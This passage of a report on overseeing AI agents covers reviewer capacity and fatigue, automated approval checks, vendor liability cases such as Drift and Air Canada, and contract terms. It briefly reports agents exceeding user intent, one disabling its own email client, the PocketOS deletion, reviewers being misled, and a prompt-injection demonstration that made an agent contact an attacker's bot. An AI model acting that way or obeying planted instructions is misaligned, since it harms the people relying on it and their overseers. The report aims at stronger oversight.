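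The default action then determines how the overload affects customers. With a hold, they wait longer and longer. If the system instead refused and closed any case that missed its deadline, the queue would stop growing, but about 20 customers a day would be turned down without anyone considering their claims. If it paid them, about 20 of the day's most suspicious refunds would go out unchecked. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a cap on review hours doesn't by itself limit the backlog. The retailer also has to limit what enters the queue.

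A queue can be slow even when the team has enough hours in total, because cases arrive in clusters and some take longer than others. Besanson estimates the wait with a standard queueing formula. For three reviewers, with cases arriving at random through their six hours, the formula gives these averages.

| Share escalated | Cases per day | Hours of review | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
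| 5% | 50 | 5 | 10 seconds |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 80 seconds |
| 15% | 150 | 15 | 8 minutes |
| 17% | 170 | 17 | 32 minutes |
| 20% | 200 | 20 | Grows every day |

Moving from 15% to 17% adds only 20 cases a day but nearly quadruples the wait. If one reviewer is ill, the other two can handle 120 cases a day, so even the 15% rule would add 30 to the backlog each day. At 10%, two reviewers could keep up, with an average wait of about 14 minutes.

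Besanson compares this wait with the time in which the company can still undo the action. If the wait is longer, the escalation can't work, and the company has to add reviewers, change the trigger or block the action.

Raising the risk threshold clears a backlog quickly because fewer cases qualify for review. If the retailer ran the 20% rule for a week and then switched to 5%, the reviewers would have room for 130 extra cases a day and would clear the backlog of 100 in less than one.

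The drawback of the 5% rule is that some wrong refunds no longer reach a reviewer. Suppose the 20% rule would flag all five of the day's wrong refunds and the 5% rule only four. Reviewing the extra 150 cases would take 15 hours and turn up one more mistake worth £400, or less than £27 for each hour of review. At least 195 of the 200 refunds flagged under the 20% rule would be fine, which makes it harder for reviewers to stay alert. If they spotted three in four of the wrong refunds under either rule, they would stop 3.75 a day under the 20% rule and 3 under the 5% rule. But if the larger load cut their success to one in two, they would stop only 2.5, and the 20% rule would lose more money.

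*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulation of 125 deliberately difficult actions by coding agents. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The system let through 42% of the dangerous actions when it escalated 64% of all actions, and 57% of the dangerous actions when it escalated everything. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed decline in the reviewer's reliability.

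Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that escalated 88% of routine actions, but never succeeded against one that escalated 26%. A fraudster could try the same on the retailer by sending dozens of odd but genuine claims before the false one.

### What happens to reviewers' attention

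Real reviewers may tire faster or slower than Turan's simulated one. The largest experiment on this with AI agents comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved Claude Code's actions as they worked. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

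At a 13.6% catch rate, the retailer's reviewers would stop one wrong refund every two days instead of three a day. They would probably do better, because the testers' main job was coding and they were working in a test environment, where mistakes would have no consequences for them. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated replacement for these requests. Still, 13.6% is so low that no company should assume its reviewers are careful without testing them.

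Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. A tool that stops asking after several approvals may therefore be acting on a user's tiredness rather than a real preference.

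Many people turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had switched from approving actions to watching them. Watching doesn't always work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

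People seem to do better when they get few requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60% of those seven. An automated check blocked about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance.

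A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and usually said yes when the agent asked, so the rules had mostly postponed the decision. The retailer would make the same mistake if its policy simply referred every uncertain case to a reviewer without telling the reviewer what would justify a refusal.

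#### What the reviewer sees

The wording of a request can matter as much as the number of requests. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

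In the experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
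| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance. The better requests took about twice as long to judge, so they use up the reviewers' hours faster. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, and half the requests they saw were bad, whereas the retailer's reviewers would see mostly harmless ones.

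For the camera, a request organised around the consequence would read, "This pays £400 while the customer still has the camera." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also showing how easy the action is to undo and what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer.

Refusing should be as easy as approving, because reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If the retailer's reviewers can approve with one click but have to write a paragraph to refuse, many will approve. The effect of deadlines is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, notes that time pressure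 made people rely more on automation in some studies and less in others.

### Limits and planted errors

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a limit, for each level of risk, on the workload a reviewer can sustain. When the work exceeds that limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. At the retailer, the limit could be 60 cases a day for each reviewer. If more cases than that needed review, the refund agent might first stop offering goodwill vouchers that need approval, and then take on new claims more slowly.

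If reviewers speed up instead, they can keep the backlog at zero, but they spend less time on each case. Fitting 200 cases into 18 hours cuts the time per case from six minutes to 5.4, which hardly anyone would notice. Fitting in 300 cuts it to 3.6. Reid and colleagues warn that review can fail silently in this way long before any particular mistake gets through. They suggest monitoring the age of the queue and the number of approvals per hour, as well as the review times and rejection rates that IMDA would track.

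The most direct test, which Reid and colleagues propose, is to insert known bad cases into the normal stream and count how many the reviewers catch. The retailer could plant two false refunds, taking 12 minutes to review, each day and make sure that approving one never sends money. After 20 working days it would have 40 results. If the reviewers caught 30, their true catch rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%. This is precise enough to tell good review from approving cases without checking them, but not to detect a small decline.

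Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake somebody thought of. Reid and colleagues therefore also suggest giving someone plenty of time to judge real past cases and comparing those answers with what reviewers decide under a normal load.

Asking reviewers how they are doing doesn't reliably show whether they are catching errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them. The paper also cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A company that changes its model should therefore recalculate how much work people need to review, even if the new model scores about the same.

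Reviewers can also lose the skill to judge cases. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some decisions for people. If the retailer's reviewers handled ten ordinary refunds a day from start to finish, they would still know what a normal one looks like.

### Can people keep up at all?

Matthias objected that having an expert check every machine is impractical, and coding agents support his objection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a typical set of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a closed area where it can do little damage. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds for a person to judge a well-organised request, and at that rate judging all 720 would take more than six and a half hours.

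OpenAI gave those 720 requests to a second AI agent, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, so only three reached the user. Other developers also use automated reviewers. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak at Cursor, reports that an automated reviewer blocks around 4% of the actions it sees, and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the check had allowed.

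A sandbox can eliminate many permission requests without anyone having to assess each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission requests by 84%.

So the objection is right about routine approvals, and automated checks are probably a better use of the retailer's money than a larger team of people clicking "approve". But these checks miss things too. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the check missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewing agent, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect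 such systems to offer firm guarantees.

These figures also come from coding, where most actions stay within one person's project. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automated approval for all his own code but checks each action himself when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf. An automated check has access to his request, but to much less information about what another team expects.

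An AI reviewer might well have approved the camera refund because the message it would have read looked normal, but a fixed check of the courier's record would have stopped it. Besanson prefers fixed rules because a second model is slow and can be unreliable in the same ways as the first. The retailer should use fixed rules wherever it can state the condition exactly, and AI checks for conditions that are hard to write as a rule, such as a customer's mention of a swollen battery. People can then decide on waivers, very large refunds and cases the checks can't settle.

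An automated check that gets one kind of claim wrong will probably get it wrong every time, so someone also has to look at what it approves. Reviewing a daily sample of 50 approved refunds would take two and a half hours, and the 50 escalated cases would take another five. That would leave the three reviewers more than ten hours for busy days, absences and the ordinary refunds that keep them in practice.

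## Dividing responsibility with vendors and other outside parties

The retailer's reviewers can hold a refund or pause the refund agent, but they have no power over the courier's agent or the vendor's model. Reid and colleagues point out that when part of the chain belongs to another company, the deployer can't inspect that company's agent, and the two companies' logs aren't linked unless somebody has arranged it. The deployer also can't reverse a commitment or recall data by itself. It has to ask for cooperation, go through a dispute procedure or sue, all of which take far longer than the action did.

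This affects the retailer's main safeguard, which is to hold each refund until the courier's record shows a collection. If the courier's agent marks the camera as collected by mistake, the payment system releases the £400. The retailer can't look inside the agent to find out why, and it may never get the money back. The courier might also use "collected" to mean that the driver scanned a label at the door, while the retailer takes it to mean that the camera is in the van. Reid and colleagues warn that a shared form doesn't prevent this, because a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things on each side.

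### The cloud computing model

Under the shared-responsibility model in cloud computing, the vendor secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it puts there. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) says early customers often assumed the vendor did both. It argues that the model doesn't carry over to agents, because cloud computing divides responsibility by layer, whereas agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. In its view, an agreement about agents would have to set out each company's powers, including the power to halt an agent, and specify who keeps the evidence and who covers the losses.

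Dividing responsibility by layer works when a failure is confined to one layer. If a disk breaks, the vendor replaces it, and if an employee picks a weak password, the customer deals with the results. The PocketOS deletion involved every layer at once, so a rule that each company looks after its own layer would not have made any of them responsible for stopping it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page on the site where the airline stated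 that it did not accept applications after travel.

Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund. Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

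The ruling is narrow. Air Canada lost because it had been negligent in not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Business Law Today also notes that this was not a court decision. The chatbot only gave information, and it was probably not built on a language model, since it answered Moffatt a few weeks before ChatGPT came out.

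Air Canada could have prevented the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy, and it was held responsible and had to pay. If another company supplied the chatbot, that company may also have been able to prevent the mistake, but Moffatt didn't need to know who it was. Air Canada would have had to recover the money from its supplier under whatever contract they had.

The airline also left gaps in its evidence. It didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. It gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's. A deployer that can't get its vendor's logs could end up in a similar position, even if the logs would have helped it.

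A German court reached a similar result in June 2026. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. So a customer harmed by the refund agent's mistake can probably hold the retailer to account, whichever company supplied the software.

### The tokens stolen from Drift

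The Air Canada case involved one mistake and one customer, while the Drift thefts of August 2025 involved hundreds of companies, many of which did not know anything was wrong until the data had been stolen.

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, made by the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records about their own customers, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. Salesloft said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that intruders got into its account at GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. In Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the use of those tokens to at least 8–18 August. The Hacker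 News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift, published a detailed timeline of what happened to it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The intruder enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 13–16 August | The intruder explores the account and counts the support cases |
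| 17 August | The intruder exports the text of the support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft cancels Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare that it is affected |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its own affected customers |

The chat agent did nothing wrong. The intruder used its permissions, and Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens just as Railway had accepted the token the coding agent found. The Drift case is therefore about what a vendor's agent is allowed to reach, and the breach would have happened the same way if Drift had contained no AI.

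#### Who could have acted

Salesloft had the best chance to prevent the thefts. Only it could protect the tokens in its systems, and the intruders had been in its GitHub account months before the thefts. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got in. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

Cloudflare could have reduced the damage by giving Drift less access. It used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, which probably did not require permission to export every support case. Afterwards it recommended giving outside tools the least access they need, limiting the addresses they can connect from and watching for unusually large exports. It also began replacing the secrets for its outside connections every week, but that might not have prevented this theft. The intruder had the data within about four and a half days of entering,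 so there was only roughly a two-in-three chance that a weekly replacement would have happened in that time. Drift would also have received the new token, and the intruder might have stolen it again.

After the thefts began, Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off every customer's connection at once. Cloudflare could have disconnected its own Drift connection at any time, but nobody had given it a reason to. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Cloudflare didn't realise that the problem might concern it, and lost three days.

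Salesloft also described the damage too narrowly at first, indicating that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google found that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A customer that relied on Salesloft's statement would have left those other tokens in place.

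#### Who had to act, and who paid

Each Salesloft customer had to investigate its own losses. Cloudflare searched the stolen text for passwords and keys, and found 104 access tokens for its own services that its customers had put in support messages. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. It apologised to its customers and wrote that "we own the consequences" of the tools it selects. Cloudflare accepted responsibility for a failure at Salesloft without a tribunal ruling, unlike Air Canada with its chatbot.

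It is less clear who finally pays. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports a proposed class action for more than 72,000 people whose personal information the breach allegedly exposed. They had done business with property companies that were customers of the software firm AppFolio, and most had probably never heard of Salesloft. They are suing both software companies because they can't know how the two have divided responsibility.

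Salesforce also faces lawsuits, though they may not all concern Drift. The Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026) reports that a federal judge combined 13 of them in January 2026. The docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows that Salesforce asked the court in May to dismiss the combined complaint and that a hearing is set for 29 October 2026.

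### European law

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to deployers, who use an AI system, and providers, who develop it or have it developed and sell it under their own name. Articles 25 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits. The retailer's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but the welfare office's version of the same chain of agents would be.

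Under Article 26, deployers have to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They also have to monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months, but this duty doesn't help them get logs that the vendor holds.

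Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes such a system substantially, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. If the retailer adapted its refund agent to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a hiring system. The original provider would normally have to cooperate and share technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply the system's parts, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs.

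The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and welfare and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. A company should check which date is in force before it relies on either article.

Srinivasan (2026) notes that splitting responsibility between provider and deployer leaves gaps when an agent does something nobody considered when designing the system. She wants lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records that make agents' actions traceable.

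The AI Act also doesn't provide compensation for victims. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for them to get evidence and prove that an AI system caused their loss, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for an AI liability law.

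The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable too, which could include the developer of a model inside someone else's agent. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise later from updates under their control. If a company refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

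But the directive protects only people, and only against death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work. The retailer couldn't use it to recover the £400, because the retailer is a company and its loss is purely financial. PocketOS couldn't have used it either, since its database held business data. For losses of this kind, companies still depend on ordinary national law and their contracts.

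### American law

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a lawsuit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada seemed to be making that argument. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper with a similar position on civil liability in general, that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap.

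Under AB 316, a company can still defend itself by arguing that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. In a Californian version of the refund dispute, neither the retailer nor its vendor could blame the agent, but they could still blame each other, so the law does little to solve the problem of many hands.

American agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, usually makes an employer liable for what an employee does at work, even if the employer was careful. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an employee. This helps victims because a company can't shift the blame to its AI agent. But they may have to show that the company was careless in how it used the agent, which could be hard when the agent does something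 new.

The law on contracts is more settled. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, which recognises contracts formed by the "electronic agents" of two parties even if no human reviewed what they did. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the party being bound. A company whose purchasing agent agrees to a bad deal should therefore expect to be bound by it.

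The uniform act protects individuals who make a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct it and they report it promptly. A customer who types "4" instead of "1" may be able to cancel. The rule isn't designed for a company whose own agent made the mistake.

It is much less clear what happens when a customer sends an agent to accept a company's terms. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz points out that the customer may not have received notice or given informed consent, and that these questions are not yet settled. If the customer's agent accepts the retailer's rule about collecting goods before paying refunds, the retailer should also email the rule to the customer.

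*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to use lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts say current law may not cover agents that go rogue. Congress is drafting bills, including Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, which would create a federal framework for agents that consumers use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

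### Should developers pay more?

Much of the recent argument is about the companies that train the models. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that gaps in liability for agents remain especially wide for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* argues that liability law should hold developers responsible for technology they profit from, instead of leaving users to bear the costs.

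Developers' control over their models is a good reason to make them liable for some losses. Suppose a new version of a model starts dropping conditions from messages, and 500 companies use it. If only deployers are liable, each company has to discover the fault and work around it without being able to see how the model was trained. The developer could correct the model once for everybody. Making the developer pay for some of the losses gives it a reason to look for such faults before release.

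Some harms also happen before there is any customer. SiliconANGLE describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the agents had been trying to pass a test. When a developer's agents cause harm during a test, there is no separate deployer, so a rule that depends on identifying one can't be applied.

There is a reasonable case for leaving most liability with deployers, though. The deployer decides what an agent may do and usually knows far more about the setting. No model developer could have known that the retailer pays refunds only after collection, or that its message to finance had no field for the rule. If developers had to pay for mistakes like the camera refund, which result from decisions they had no part in, they would probably raise prices or forbid riskier uses, and small developers who give their models away might stop. Deployers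 would also have less reason to design their handoffs well.

It is simpler for victims too. A customer knows which shop she bought the camera from. If she had to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the platform or the shop's instructions, she might well give up.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) distinguishes liability to someone who voluntarily relies on an agent from liability to outsiders. The retailer chose its agent, could test it and could negotiate over who bears which losses, while the customer did none of this. The deployer should therefore normally compensate an outsider first and then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. To recover it, the deployer needs evidence of the fault and a contract that doesn't exclude the claim. If the harm is so large that the deployer can't pay, the victim needs a direct claim against the developer.

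#### Tame and wild animals

Older English law had a similar problem with animals, which also act without their owners' instructions. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a bear, was liable for any injury it caused, however careful he had been. The keeper of a tame animal, such as a dog, was generally liable for an attack only if he knew that particular animal was dangerous.

Under the same distinction, an AI agent with narrow permissions and a long record of good behaviour would count as tame. Its deployer would become liable after learning of a fault, so the head of customer service couldn't plead ignorance after the first week of wrong refunds. An agent with open-ended powers, such as the agent with command-line access that disabled its own email client, would count as wild, and whoever kept it would be liable for any harm it caused. This would reward companies for limiting what their agents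 can do.

The comparison has two weak points. A dog's temperament doesn't change overnight, but a vendor can replace the model inside a tame agent without the deployer noticing. The old rules also made the keeper liable and barely covered the breeder, who has no further influence after selling a puppy. A model developer, however, may go on running the model for every customer.

### Terms that close the gaps

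Contracts determine much of how the companies divide responsibility between themselves, whatever victims' legal rights are. The six terms below address the problems that came up at Air Canada, Cloudflare and PocketOS. The figures are suggestions for the retailer's contract with its platform vendor.

| Term | What the retailer could ask for | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Two weeks' warning before the vendor changes the model or a default setting, and the option to keep the old version until then | A tested agent starts to behave differently |
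| Access to logs | A full record of the agent's actions for the retailer, within two days of a request and for at least a year | The retailer can't prove what happened |
| Contact with a response time | A named role that answers at any hour and can intervene within 30 minutes | Nobody at the vendor picks up |
| Power to suspend | A control that lets the retailer stop the agent and cancel its tokens by itself | The retailer has to wait while losses mount |
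| Indemnity | Repayment when the vendor's fault leads to a claim against the retailer | The retailer pays for a fault it couldn't prevent |
| Joint incident response | A warning within 24 hours of a suspected theft, and an agreed plan for who investigates and who tells customers | The vendor knows about a problem days before its customers do |

The power to suspend is probably the most valuable of these because it works without anyone else's cooperation. If requests arrive evenly through the day and night, the refund agent handles about 20 in the half hour the retailer might wait for the vendor's contact. The control has to cancel the agent's tokens as well as stop its software.

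The vendor should send the warning in the last row when it suspects a theft, before confirming it. Some warnings will be false, and the retailer will sometimes disconnect a useful tool unnecessarily. But if a customer had known on 20 August what Salesloft suspected, it could have started replacing its keys three days sooner. The warning should also say what the vendor doesn't yet know, since its first assessment of the damage may be wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on a joint response plan before any incident and requiring each company to report incidents to the others.

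An indemnity covers losses only up to its limit. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees, which is £60,000 if the retailer pays £5,000 a month. If a change to the vendor's model causes five wrong refunds a day at £400 each, the losses reach that cap in 30 days, and the retailer bears any further losses. The retailer could ask for a higher cap on losses from changes the vendor makes without notice, which would also encourage the vendor to give notice.

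Large vendors rarely negotiate with small customers, so a company the size of PocketOS will usually have to accept standard terms. It should look for a vendor whose product already includes a stop control and downloadable logs. It can also give the vendor's agent narrow permissions and keep its own record of every request, neither of which requires the vendor's agreement. If a vendor offers neither logs nor a way to stop its agent, the company shouldn't use that agent for anything whose loss would seriously harm the business.

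None of these terms relieves the retailer of its duty to its own customers. The head of customer service is still responsible for the refund, and the table of owners should list the contract only as one of her tools. Someone at the retailer besides the lawyer who negotiated the contract also has to know what it allows, or rights such as access to the vendor's logs will be of no use.

The courier's contract should define "collected", set a deadline for the courier to correct a wrong entry, and specify whose record counts if the two companies disagree. Reid and colleagues recommend dispute clauses because, without them, each company can insist that its own agent acted correctly. The retailer and the courier could agree, for instance, that a collection becomes final only when the depot scans the parcel that evening. Customers would wait a few hours longer, but scanning a label by mistake at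 the door would no longer release any money.

### When both companies send an agent

Reid and colleagues' example of a server purchase shows what else companies can agree on. In the example, a company lowered its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent never checked the limit again. Another check would have caught the mistake, but the seller can't see whether the buyer has made one. Once the deal closes, the buyer can reverse it only through the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace can add two protections that don't depend on the buyer's agent rechecking its limit.

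#### Acknowledging the terms

Before the deal becomes binding, each agent sends a structured acknowledgement of what it believes it is agreeing to. For a $16,000 server purchase, the buyer's version would state the model, the quantity, the total price, the delivery date and the person who authorised the purchase. The seller's would state the same from its side.

Software then compares the two acknowledgements and stops the deal if they conflict, for example if the buyer expects delivery to the office and the seller expects the buyer to fetch the servers. The buyer's own system also checks the price against the limit in force at that moment, and refuses the deal because $16,000 exceeds the $10,000 limit.

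The limit has to come from the buyer's permission system, not the agent. If the agent filled it in from memory, the acknowledgement would show a limit of $20,000 and the deal would look fine. Comparing what the two sides wrote can also miss a misunderstanding. Both could write "delivery on 1 June" when the buyer means the day the servers arrive and the seller means the day they leave the warehouse. Reid and colleagues therefore also want the marketplace to define important terms for everyone.

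#### A clearance period

The second protection is a clearance period after the agreement, when either company can still cancel. During this time, the seller reserves the servers but doesn't ship them. If the buyer's system failed to check the limit, the person responsible for the purchase sees $16,000 in the acknowledgement and cancels.

The marketplace should count the period in working hours so that it doesn't run out over a weekend. It should send the acknowledgement to one named person, as with any other escalation.

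Clearance periods also tie up the seller's stock. If a seller takes 50 orders a day and each clears after two days, it has stock for about 100 orders set aside at any time. A buyer could abuse this by having its agent reserve servers from three sellers and then cancelling the two more expensive orders. A small cancellation fee would discourage this. The marketplace could also exempt orders under, say, $1,000 from the clearance period, because a quick sale is worth more than the chance to cancel for orders that small.

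For the largest deals, a person can approve the purchase before the agent commits, as with the retailer's largest refunds.

#### Leaving the agreed channel

These protections apply only inside the marketplace. The other side's agent might suggest finishing the deal elsewhere, by sending a link to another website or proposing a different messaging service. If the buyer's agent follows, it loses the shared definitions, the clearance period and the dispute process. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs, which used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. They advise restricting each agent to a list of approved services and treating any address the other side supplies as mere text.

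The retailer has no such agreement with the agent that a customer sends to argue for a refund. It can't require that agent to acknowledge terms in a set format, and it may not know it is dealing with an agent. Its best protection is to rely on the courier's record instead of the agent's word, and to send the £400 only to the card used to pay for the order.

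## Approving deployment and testing the arrangement

Someone at the retailer has to approve the refund agent's release before it pays any customers. A risk assessor might ask for a list of everything the agent could do. The engineers could write such a list for a payroll program in a morning. For the refund agent, they can list its tools, but not every order in which it might use them or what it will write to an angry customer.

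Reid and colleagues treat approving general-purpose agents for deployment as an open problem. Conventional risk management expects an organisation to describe each new activity in full and assess it before launch. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, and it may handle the same case differently on different days. Assessors therefore either refuse to authorise the agent or narrow it until it fits the usual process, and many agents never get past the experimental stage.

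An assessor also has little to gain from approving an agent. Her signature is on the form if the agent pays wrong refunds, but nobody adds up the staff time lost if she refuses to approve it. At five minutes per refund, the retailer loses more than 400 staff hours for each working week of delay.

### How many projects stall, and why

In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said their organisations were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at about 22%. Roughly a third of the larger organisations and 37% of the smaller ones were still experimenting with agents or piloting them.

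The survey doesn't show how many of those pilots had stalled, because a pilot that began in April counts the same as one that has made no progress for a year. Among the larger organisations, the share still experimenting or piloting fell by about ten percentage points over the year, so some projects evidently move past the pilot stage.

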